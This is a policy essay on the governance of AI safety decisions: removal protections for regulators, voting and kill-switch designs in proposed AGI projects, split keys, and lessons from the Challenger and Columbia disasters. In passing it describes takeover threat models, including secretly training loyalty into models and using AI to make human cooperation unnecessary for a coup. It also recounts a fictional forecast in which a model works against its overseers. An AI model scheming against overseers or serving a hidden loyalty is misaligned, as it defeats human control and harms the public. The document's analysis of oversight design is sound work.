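Congress could create an AI safety regulator with the power to block a release. Its independence would depend partly on whether the president could dismiss its leaders. The Constitution says how the president appoints senior officials but, apart from impeachment, does not say who may dismiss them. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that the president could generally remove executive officials he had appointed.

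Nine years later the Court made a large exception in *Humphrey's Executor*. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission because they disagreed about policy. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The justices unanimously upheld that limit, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later gave the same protection to members of many other commissions.

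The exception does not cover a regulator led by one person. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court ruled five to four that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal. Protecting the single head of an AI regulator with broad powers would face the same objection. The ruling still allowed such protection for members of some expert commissions, and for lower-ranking officials with narrow duties and no power to make policy.

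In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming that she had done anything wrong. In her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court took up whether to overrule its 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, and whether judges can keep an official in office against the president's wishes. That September the Court allowed Trump to keep her out while it considered the case. Anyone drafting an AI safety law would therefore be unwise to rely on *Humphrey's Executor*, and would do better to look for protections that would work even if the president could dismiss every commissioner.

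Congress could model an AI regulator on the Federal Reserve, but the courts might not give its leaders the same protection from dismissal. When the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of two other agencies in May 2025, it set the Fed apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". It based that distinction on the history of the early national banks, which an AI regulator doesn't share. Protecting technical staff from dismissal would be legally safer. Those staff could then put an honest assessment on the record, though their superiors could still overrule it.

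Congress could also make dismissal slower and more public by requiring advance notice and reasons. It has done this for inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them, partly because Trump could then have given notice and dismissed them again.

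A stronger approach would put the safety standard into the statute, so that releasing a model that did not meet it would be illegal no matter who ran the agency. A new regulator could still approve a dangerous model, but Congress could let states or affected companies challenge the approval in court, before judges the president cannot dismiss. The law would have to require a waiting period before an approval takes effect, because a court cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. State regulators offer another check because the president cannot remove them, although Congress can override state law.

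## Who would have the last word in a single or joint AI project

Several published plans would go further than regulating other people's projects and put the most advanced AI development into a single project, run by one government or by several together. Most of these projects would aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can. With only one project, much would depend on who inside it could start a training run, deploy a model, stop either one, and overrule a stop.

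### Who decides in each plan

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an early plan, leaves all four questions open. It proposed a treaty organisation that alone could train AI using more than a set amount of computing power. Member governments would make cloud companies block larger training runs everywhere else. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, redesign them to be provably safe, and only then build stronger ones. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

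The plan does not say who would apply this strict rule. It names no body to judge whether a proof is good enough, start or stop a run, deploy a model or overrule a stop. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, would let work proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe and beneficial. This wording does not settle what happens if the leaders are satisfied and the experts are not.

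*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a later plan for an American project, is much more specific. It recommends a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The staff would have to convince the board that a model was safe before training it, after the main stage of training, before using it inside the project, and before giving it access to new systems or data. Each approval would need a supermajority, so a minority of the board could stop the project from going ahead.

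Stopping would be much easier than starting. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated senior colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from higher up, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt. This is the reverse of a launch order, because the president's sole authority would be to stop. But anyone able to remove the board's members could still get around its refusals.

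Joint projects also have to divide power between governments. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws lessons from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Each member's share of the vote depended on its use of the network. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed votes worth 12.5 per cent from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans.

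For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Americans could then outvote a united Europe with those three countries' support, though they still could not act alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

American power in Intelsat shrank from 1973, when new agreements capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent and took the management of the system away from an American company. The United States had agreed in 1964 to renegotiate later because it wanted control over the early choices and expected its technical lead to narrow. An AI project might not follow this pattern. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to accept such a deal if its dominance is growing. A fairer vote nine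 years later would also come too late if the first very capable model is the dangerous one.

Forethought returned to the idea in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which contains a draft treaty that its author describes as work in progress and probably wrong in the details. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would share 10 per cent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no votes.

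Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A simple majority would decide everything else. Starting a training run inside the project is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently start one alone. A safety policy, which two-thirds of the votes must approve, would give the other members some protection, but the plan does not say who would judge whether a particular run complied with it.

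The two-thirds rule may also be weaker than it looks. The draft treaty omits the condition about founders and is unclear about whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all shares or only of voting shares. If it means all shares, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent, which is almost everything the other founders own. If only voting shares count and companies have bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 per cent that carries votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could deploy a model over the objections of every other country. Elsewhere the plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, which suggests that the rule is meant to count all shares, but a real treaty would have to make this explicit.

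Besides voting, the plan has two safeguards meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The plan does not say whether one leader could use a switch alone, or who could order a restart afterwards.

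| | MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | US project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Joint project (Forethought, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Not specified | Board, by supermajority | Apparently a simple majority, which the US has |
| Deploy a model | Not specified | Board, by supermajority, for use inside the project | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Stop | Required if safety is unproven, but no body named | Any technical employee at first; the president | Founders' leaders, through kill switches |
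| Overrule a stop | Not specified | Board, after a stop by staff | Not specified |

Partners might get more influence by joining in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a plan in which American allies would first pay for a pilot project with the United States and expand it only if it went well. They could withhold money or chips at each stage if the Americans ignored their objections. Like Britain's influence over the bomb, this leverage would shrink once the project no longer needed their help.

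### When a leader no longer needs the staff

All these rules assume that the project will keep obeying them as it becomes more powerful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that existing plans don't convincingly explain what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it has that power. Competing developers have the expertise and the incentive to expose each other's misconduct. A single project would lose that outside check and would also be closer to the government. The paper therefore concludes, very tentatively, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good.

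The 2026 plan is more favourable to a joint project, mainly because each country would fear the others and insist on limits. This is a reason to prefer several governments to one, but it does not show that the limits would hold.

Leaders have so far needed the cooperation of many other people to do much, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could change this. Someone trying to seize power illegally today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and experts to keep things working. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need to persuade them. One person, or a very small group, might then be able to take over even an established democracy.

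They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could secretly train loyalty to himself into models that other people then use, including in weapons. Or a few people could keep the best models for themselves and use the models' abilities in hacking, persuasion and planning to gain power until nobody could stop them.

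*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that a government could use AI to watch its population without recruiting millions of willing helpers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even a dictator now depends on a coalition of supporters, but would no longer need them if obedient AI could run the state. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a company could gain this kind of power without anyone planning it, if a government came to rely on its AI for critical operations.

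The argument applies to a safety authority well before anyone attempts a coup. A director who wants to overrule the safety team still needs engineers to start the run and researchers to fix what goes wrong, and the project stops if they walk out. Once AI does most of that work, the director could lose the whole safety team and still continue the project.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers forbid and monitor such misuse, test models for hidden loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent organisations. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Some of these safeguards would be harder to use in a single project. A government might have no second supplier to buy from, and sharing a model more widely gives thieves more places to steal it from.

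One reason to doubt the argument is that AI may take over desk work long before it can replace soldiers or repair a power station, so people would have time to notice and resist. But a leader would only have to replace enough people that the rest couldn't stop him. Another reason is that a leader who relied on AI alone would have to trust that it was loyal, with few people left to check. That might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one might try anyway and lose control of the AI, which would be worse for everybody.

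The need for human cooperation has also been an unreliable check on leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff used their power to bring him back. They might have acted differently over a release they thought would kill people, but nobody has tested that.

AI could provide a new check if developers trained it to refuse illegal or dangerous orders from anyone, including the director. Such a model could not be fired for refusing, but whoever controls its training could retrain it to comply, so the charter would have to cover changes to the model's instructions as well as decisions to use it. The 2026 Forethought plan partly does this by making limits on the model's instructions a major decision and proposing that no model be loyal to a single country or person.

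In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an oversight committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using a model that researchers suspect of working against them. In one ending, the committee keeps using the model, and AI eventually destroys humanity. In the other, it slows down and people keep control, but a handful of committee members command the most powerful AI in the world. They have its instructions written so that it answers to the committee as a whole and will not help one member plot against the others. The story shows how a body set up to restrain a project could become the small group that the coup argument warns about, though it is not evidence of how a real committee would vote.

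### Whether anyone should be able to overrule a stop

Even a good safety team can make many mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of every 100 proposed releases are dangerous. The team blocks nine of them, but it also wrongly blocks nine of the 90 harmless releases. It has judged 90 per cent of the cases correctly, but half of its 18 refusals are mistakes.

A director who could recognise those mistakes would do some good by overruling them. But suppose he overrules six of the nine mistaken refusals and two of the nine correct ones. Six harmless models come out sooner, but the number of dangerous releases rises from one to three. His decisions do more good than harm only if a dangerous release is less than three times as harmful as a needless delay. If a dangerous release would cause mass death and a delay would lose a few months' revenue, they do far more harm than good.

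The case for letting a leader overrule the safety team therefore depends on cases where delay is itself dangerous. A blocked model might be the best tool for fixing security flaws that criminals are already using, or an adversary might be about to finish a system with weaker safeguards. Someone then has to weigh the danger of delay against the danger of going ahead, and the safety team may know a lot about only the second. An accountable leader has a better claim to make that judgement, especially an elected one.

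Someone might also stop a run for reasons unrelated to safety. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an insider could sabotage the project while pretending to be worried, and would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. But a leader who can overrule a pause in an emergency has a reason to claim that an emergency exists. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that fear of being overtaken by an adversary could tempt a project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

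### Four possible charters

A charter could let the safety authority advise and the leader decide. Decisions would be quick, and everyone would know whom to blame for a bad one. The leader would also have less reason to fill the safety team with allies, since it could not block anything. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a way to make advice harder to ignore, based on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power stations. A panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. In her version, the objector could appeal, and could stay anonymous by having a representative present the objection.

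A leader can still reject good advice, and staff who expect this may stop objecting. The second problem is harder to notice because outsiders can't easily tell whether a quiet team has given up or has no concerns. An auditor might notice that the final recommendation left out problems described in the test reports, or that anonymous complaints were rising while formal objections had stopped. Withheld objections would be easier to detect if the safety team had to send its recommendation to an outside body before the leader saw it.

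Under a stronger charter, the safety authority would have a veto that the director could overrule. To do so, the director would have to sign a document stating the objection and explaining why the project should go ahead anyway. The sponsors would receive it before the run or release began. The director could still act in an emergency but could not later claim that nobody had objected. Engineers would also have a simple rule to follow, because they could not lawfully proceed after a veto without the signed document.

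This works only if someone who reads the document can act on it. In a secret government project, the only readers might be officials who owe their jobs to the leader who signed it. The waiting period also has to be long enough for them to act, particularly before a release of weights, which nobody can undo. If overruling had become routine, the documents would show reasons copied from one to the next, an emergency every month, and some signatures dated after the run had started. Having no overrides at all would not prove that the system was working, because the director might be persuading staff to withdraw their objections beforehand.

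The charter could instead let only a supermajority of sponsors, rather than the director, overrule the safety authority. The sponsors could then correct the safety authority's mistakes, but no single leader could overrule it alone. This suits a joint project best, since governments with different interests are less likely to make the same error.

The details of the vote would matter a great deal, as the 52 per cent American share shows, and so would who can veto whom. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to restrict AI development, lets a technical body set limits quickly but gives every member of its executive council a veto over that body's decisions, so one government could cancel a new safety limit that all the others supported. Under this charter, the safety authority's refusal would instead have to stand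 unless most governments voted to lift it.

Even a well-designed supermajority rule could fail if all the sponsors feared the same rival, because two-thirds of them might then vote to go ahead every time. A dominant sponsor could also avoid the vote by calling a major decision minor, or by replacing the head of safety with someone who would not object. The charter should therefore require the same supermajority to dismiss the head of safety or change the list of major decisions. Outsiders could watch for a dismissal shortly before an important release, or for small countries that changed their votes after the largest sponsor offered them chips or money.

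The remaining design would rely on technology as well as law. The project would encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among several people or governments, so that nobody could use the model until enough of them agreed. Large training runs could also require several keys. Under the 2026 Forethought plan, six of the nine founders (two-thirds) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, if this proves technically feasible. A director could not get around this rule by finding obedient engineers or replacing them with AI.

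Keyholders are useful only if they judge independently. Suppose each of the nine has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least six approve it is about 0.3 per cent. But if five of the others always follow the United States, the chance is 20 per cent, the same as if the United States decided alone.

Keys could also be built into the chips that run AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines devices that would make chips enforce an agreed set of rules. If changing the rules required everyone's approval, any one party could block the whole industry. The paper suggests this might be desirable for AI research, because it would give all the major parties a say in a decision that could affect everyone's survival. A government that rejected new rules could fall back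 on a more restrictive basic set, which would still let it use small models. Keyholders might then be more willing to refuse, because they would lose less by doing so.

Dividing the key to a model's weights among several people protects the weights better before use than during it. The computers running the model need the weights in usable form, and unless special hardware protects them there, whoever controls the data centre might be able to copy them. The keyholders could not then prevent the copy from being used by refusing to unlock the original. Dividing the key also doesn't help with an emergency stop, which one person should be able to trigger, though a restart should require several.

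Some of these failures would leave traces, such as an unexplained copy of the weights or approvals that arrived too quickly for anyone to have read the safety report. The project could also test the locks by occasionally having enough keyholders to block an ordinary run refuse it without warning the staff. An outside inspector would check that the run did not start.

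## Where the comparison with nuclear launch holds and where it fails

Split keys, co-signers and coded locks all come from nuclear command. Whether they suit an AI project depends on how closely overriding a safety decision resembles ordering a nuclear launch.

### Speed and the reasons for it

A president responding to a missile attack may have less than ten minutes to decide. A director deciding whether to train or release a model usually has days or longer, and a second official could read the test results in that time. In this respect, the director's decision is more like using nuclear weapons first than retaliating, so the need for speed gives the director little reason to decide alone.

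AI emergencies can still develop in minutes, for instance when a model starts attacking computers outside its test environment. But the urgent step then is to stop the model, and a veto over going ahead doesn't delay that. The main exception is when defenders need a model to counter an attack already under way. Even then, the director could ask to give it only to the defenders, and the safety authority could judge that request faster than a general release.

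Nuclear planners want speed mainly to deter attack. An enemy who believes the president can always respond in time has less reason to attack, so the power to decide quickly can be useful even if no president ever uses it. AI developers want speed because they are racing competitors, and a director's power to overrule the safety team doesn't deter those competitors. The developer gains from that power only by using it, which means taking the risk the safety team objected to. Requiring a second signature would therefore slow an AI developer somewhat without weakening any deterrent.

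In one way, though, an AI race puts more strain on safeguards than nuclear deterrence does. Presidents feel hurried during nuclear crises, which are rare, but the director of an AI project can point to a competitor at every meeting. The checks on the director therefore have to withstand moderate pressure all year.

### Setting aside a refusal

A president who orders a strike doesn't have to overrule anyone, because no official has the job of deciding whether the strike is wise. A director who overrides the safety authority rejects a finding by the people responsible for making it. This should make him more careful, since he needs a reason to think they are wrong and will look very bad if they turn out to be right.

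But an override is also more dangerous than an ordinary decision by the same director, because the safety authority has already picked out the worrying cases. In the earlier example of a team judging 100 releases, half of the 18 it refused were dangerous, compared with one of the 82 it approved.

The two decisions also have different defaults. If a president does nothing, the missiles stay in their silos. By the time a safety authority objects to a release, the project has usually spent heavily on the model and may have promised it to customers. Everyone therefore expects the release to happen unless somebody stops it, which puts the safety authority at a disadvantage.

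### Helpers, witnesses and second chances

An AI project depends on many specialists who can resign, so until AI can replace them, its director has less power to act alone than a president has over nuclear launch. The threat of resignation is a weaker check on decisions that take few people to carry out. For example, publishing the weights of a finished model might take only one person with access to them.

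The whole world would soon know that a president had used a nuclear weapon, but the public might never learn that a director had overruled his safety team. Jeremy Stone expected presidents to obey a law on first use partly because they would have to answer for breaking it. A director whose override stays secret doesn't have to answer for it, and if the model causes harm a year later, investigators may not trace the harm to his decision. Of the differences between the two cases, this is the strongest reason not to rely on the director's restraint.

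Nobody can call back a missile, but a developer can stop a training run or withdraw a model that runs only on the developer's computers. This is a good reason to give a director more freedom over reversible decisions, provided somebody is watching closely enough to notice trouble in time. But publishing a model's weights is as final as a launch, and so is letting a model copy itself to computers that the developer doesn't control. Even a model that can be withdrawn becomes harder to withdraw once hospitals or armies depend on it.

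### Fifty decisions

No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. But an AI project has to decide repeatedly whether to train, deploy or release a model, so even a small chance of error in each decision adds up.

Even a small risk of a mistaken override adds up quickly over repeated decisions. Suppose a project makes 50 safety decisions, each with a 2 per cent chance that the director overrides a correct refusal. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken override is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. To keep the total below 10 per cent, the project would have to cut the risk at each decision to about 0.2 per cent. If an override also required the agreement of a second official, who wrongly agreed one time in five independently of the director, the risk would fall to 0.4 per cent per decision and about 18 per cent overall.

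Real decisions are unlikely to be independent, because the same director makes them under the same pressures. In the extreme case they all go the same way, so a project has a 98 per cent chance of no mistaken overrides and a 2 per cent chance of 50. The average is still one, as with independent decisions, but all the mistakes occur in the few projects that have 50.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose nine directors in ten are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken override at each decision, while the tenth is reckless and has an 11 per cent chance. The average is still 2 per cent. The chance of at least one mistaken override in 50 decisions falls to about 46 per cent, but a reckless director makes five or six mistaken overrides on average.

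This correlation makes the project safer overall if a single mistake would be catastrophic, and makes the first mistake a valuable warning if the project can survive it. Before the first decision, there is a 10 per cent chance that the director is reckless. If he then makes a mistaken override, that chance rises to 55 per cent, and the risk of another at the next decision rises from 2 to 6.5 per cent. If the sponsors found out about the mistake, they would have good reason to review his powers.

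An override that does no visible harm can also make the next one feel safer, so the risk may grow over time instead of staying at 2 per cent. Something similar happened at NASA, which had launched the space shuttle 24 times before it lost Challenger.

### The night before Challenger

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. NASA had recognised since 1982 that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. In July 1985, after evidence that a main seal had failed on an earlier flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials in charge of launches knew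 about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch in Florida was 26°F (−3°C). The cold alarmed Thiokol's engineers, and on a conference call at 5:45 p.m. the company suggested a delay. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to warn Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Reinartz decided not to, and later testified that he had heard questions about the launch but not a recommendation to delay it.

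A larger call began at 8:45 p.m. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that a cold O-ring would seal its joint more slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had leaked past them than on any other flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, therefore recommended against launching with the seals below that temperature.

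The evidence was incomplete. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he said he couldn't quantify his concern when asked.

Mulloy rejected the reasoning, and another Marshall official, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Mulloy reportedly asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the commission that the quotation was out of context, and that he had been objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. But Hardy said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections. Joseph Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programme, had already declined to recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

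Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when they saw the managers weren't listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that the main seal could survive three times the worst damage seen so far, and that a second seal would hold if the first failed.

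At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call. He said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. The NASA managers told him that it wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

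Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They warned him that NASA might lose some of the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but did not mention the argument about the seals.

| Person | Position | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Managers at Marshall | Thiokol's original advice and its reversal |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the chain of command for launches | That some people at Thiokol had objected and that the company now recommended launching |
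| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
| Arnold Aldrich | Head of the shuttle programme | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
| Jesse Moore | NASA's head of space flight, at the top of the launch chain | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up just over a minute into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

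### How the objection lost its force

Hardy's remark shows that Thiokol had something close to a veto. If the company had repeated its refusal, the launch would probably not have gone ahead that morning. NASA's managers didn't need to override the objection, because Thiokol withdrew it. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied directing the company to reconsider, but McDonald told the commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess the data because the 53-degree recommendation "was not considered acceptable".

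The managers had also reversed the burden of proof. Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly, but Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved the seals would all fail, because five of them held even on the fatal flight. An AI safety team would be in the same position if a director demanded proof that a model would cause a disaster. The team could rarely prove harm in advance, even though it could often show that the tests don't cover a risk.

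Mulloy's faith in the shuttle's record was natural but mistaken. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* counts two fatal accidents in the shuttle's first 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8 per cent. If every flight carried that risk, there was about a 65 per cent chance that the first 24 would all succeed, so their success was weak evidence that the seals were safe. The commission described how NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the fault in the seals, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

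A second contractor's warning also failed to stop the launch that morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch tower might damage it and told NASA it could not assure that the launch was safe. NASA officials did not take this as a refusal. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous but still thought the decision to launch was questionable. It also found that ice had not caused the accident. A safety authority can avoid this ambiguity by giving a plain yes or no, under a rule that treats anything less than yes as no.

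After the disaster, Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the recommendation. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how many Thiokol engineers opposed the flight. Both were speaking in hindsight, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that the people in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts. If that is right, telling Aldrich and Moore could have saved the crew even without a stronger veto.

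### What the Columbia board recommended

Seventeen years later, a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that might have shown it. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found only "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program", although it had expected a much stronger safety organisation than the "silent safety" system of the Challenger years.

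The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical engineering authority. Under the Board's *Recommendations*, this body would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

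Each of these powers would have mattered in 1986. With them in place, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint himself. His office could not have classed damage to the seals as normal, a classification that had kept the damage out of the anomaly reports sent to Aldrich. Somebody without a launch date to meet would have had to agree that the shuttle was ready. The aviation journalist Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

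The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) predicted that NASA would be very careful at first and then relax, as large organisations tend to do after an accident. It called for permanent changes in who held authority, so that safety would not depend on people remembering the disaster. Because NASA answers only to the White House and Congress, the board left enforcement to them.

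### Who may overrule a dissent at NASA today

NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe the agency's technical authority system as its response to this recommendation. NASA split the role among three kinds of officials, who cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. They oversee projects independently of the managers who run them.

The separation is sometimes incomplete. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, an older guide, allowed an engineer with this authority to also serve as a project's systems engineering manager, subject to special provisions. It argued that this was compatible with the principle that nobody can grade their own work. A small project may not have enough experts to separate the two jobs, but an engineer who holds both may have to object to a plan they helped write.

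According to NASA's training slides *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), anyone who thinks a decision is seriously against the agency's interests can raise a formal dissent. The disagreement must be substantive and important enough to need a timely decision from higher management. The technical authorities guide the dissent through the process, and it can rise through successive levels to the NASA administrator, the head of the agency. The slides also describe informal dissent, which a person can make formal "without retribution or suppression" after consulting colleagues and documenting the disagreement.

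The administrator can therefore have the last word. A dissenting engineer has a right to an answer from above but no veto, much like under an AI charter that lets the director overrule a refusal on the record. The president appoints the administrator and can dismiss him or her, so a president determined to see a launch go ahead could pressure the administrator to approve it.

A process like this could have taken the 1986 dispute over the seals past Reinartz to Aldrich and Moore, but only if somebody had used it. When Reinartz asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed, the Thiokol engineers stayed silent, and Boisjoly later said he respected management's right to decide. An AI company could avoid relying on one brave person by automatically escalating every initial refusal, even if the safety team later withdraws it.

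### A missing veto and a lost one

No one in the American launch system has the authority to veto a president's order, so protecting against a reckless one would require a new rule that someone else must agree to it.

NASA already had reviews, written standards and a contractor whose refusal would probably have stopped the launch. The objection failed because the contractor wanted to keep NASA as a customer and the people who heard the objection had a schedule to meet. Another layer of approval would have helped only if the new reviewers had heard the original objection and had not been under the same pressures.

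NASA is a closer precedent than nuclear launch for an AI company. NASA's managers made the same kind of decision many times, heard a specialist's objection to one of them, and faced pressure from a schedule rather than from incoming missiles. Nuclear launch is the better precedent for a president who orders a developer to release a model, because nobody at the top of NASA knew about the objection, let alone chose to reject it.

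An AI failure may also be harder to investigate than the shuttle disaster. Challenger broke up in front of television cameras, and within weeks a commission was questioning everyone who had been on the call. If a model causes harm slowly, or on computers the developer can't see, there may be no obvious moment to begin an inquiry. A written record of each refusal, including those the safety team later withdrew, would at least give investigators a place to start.
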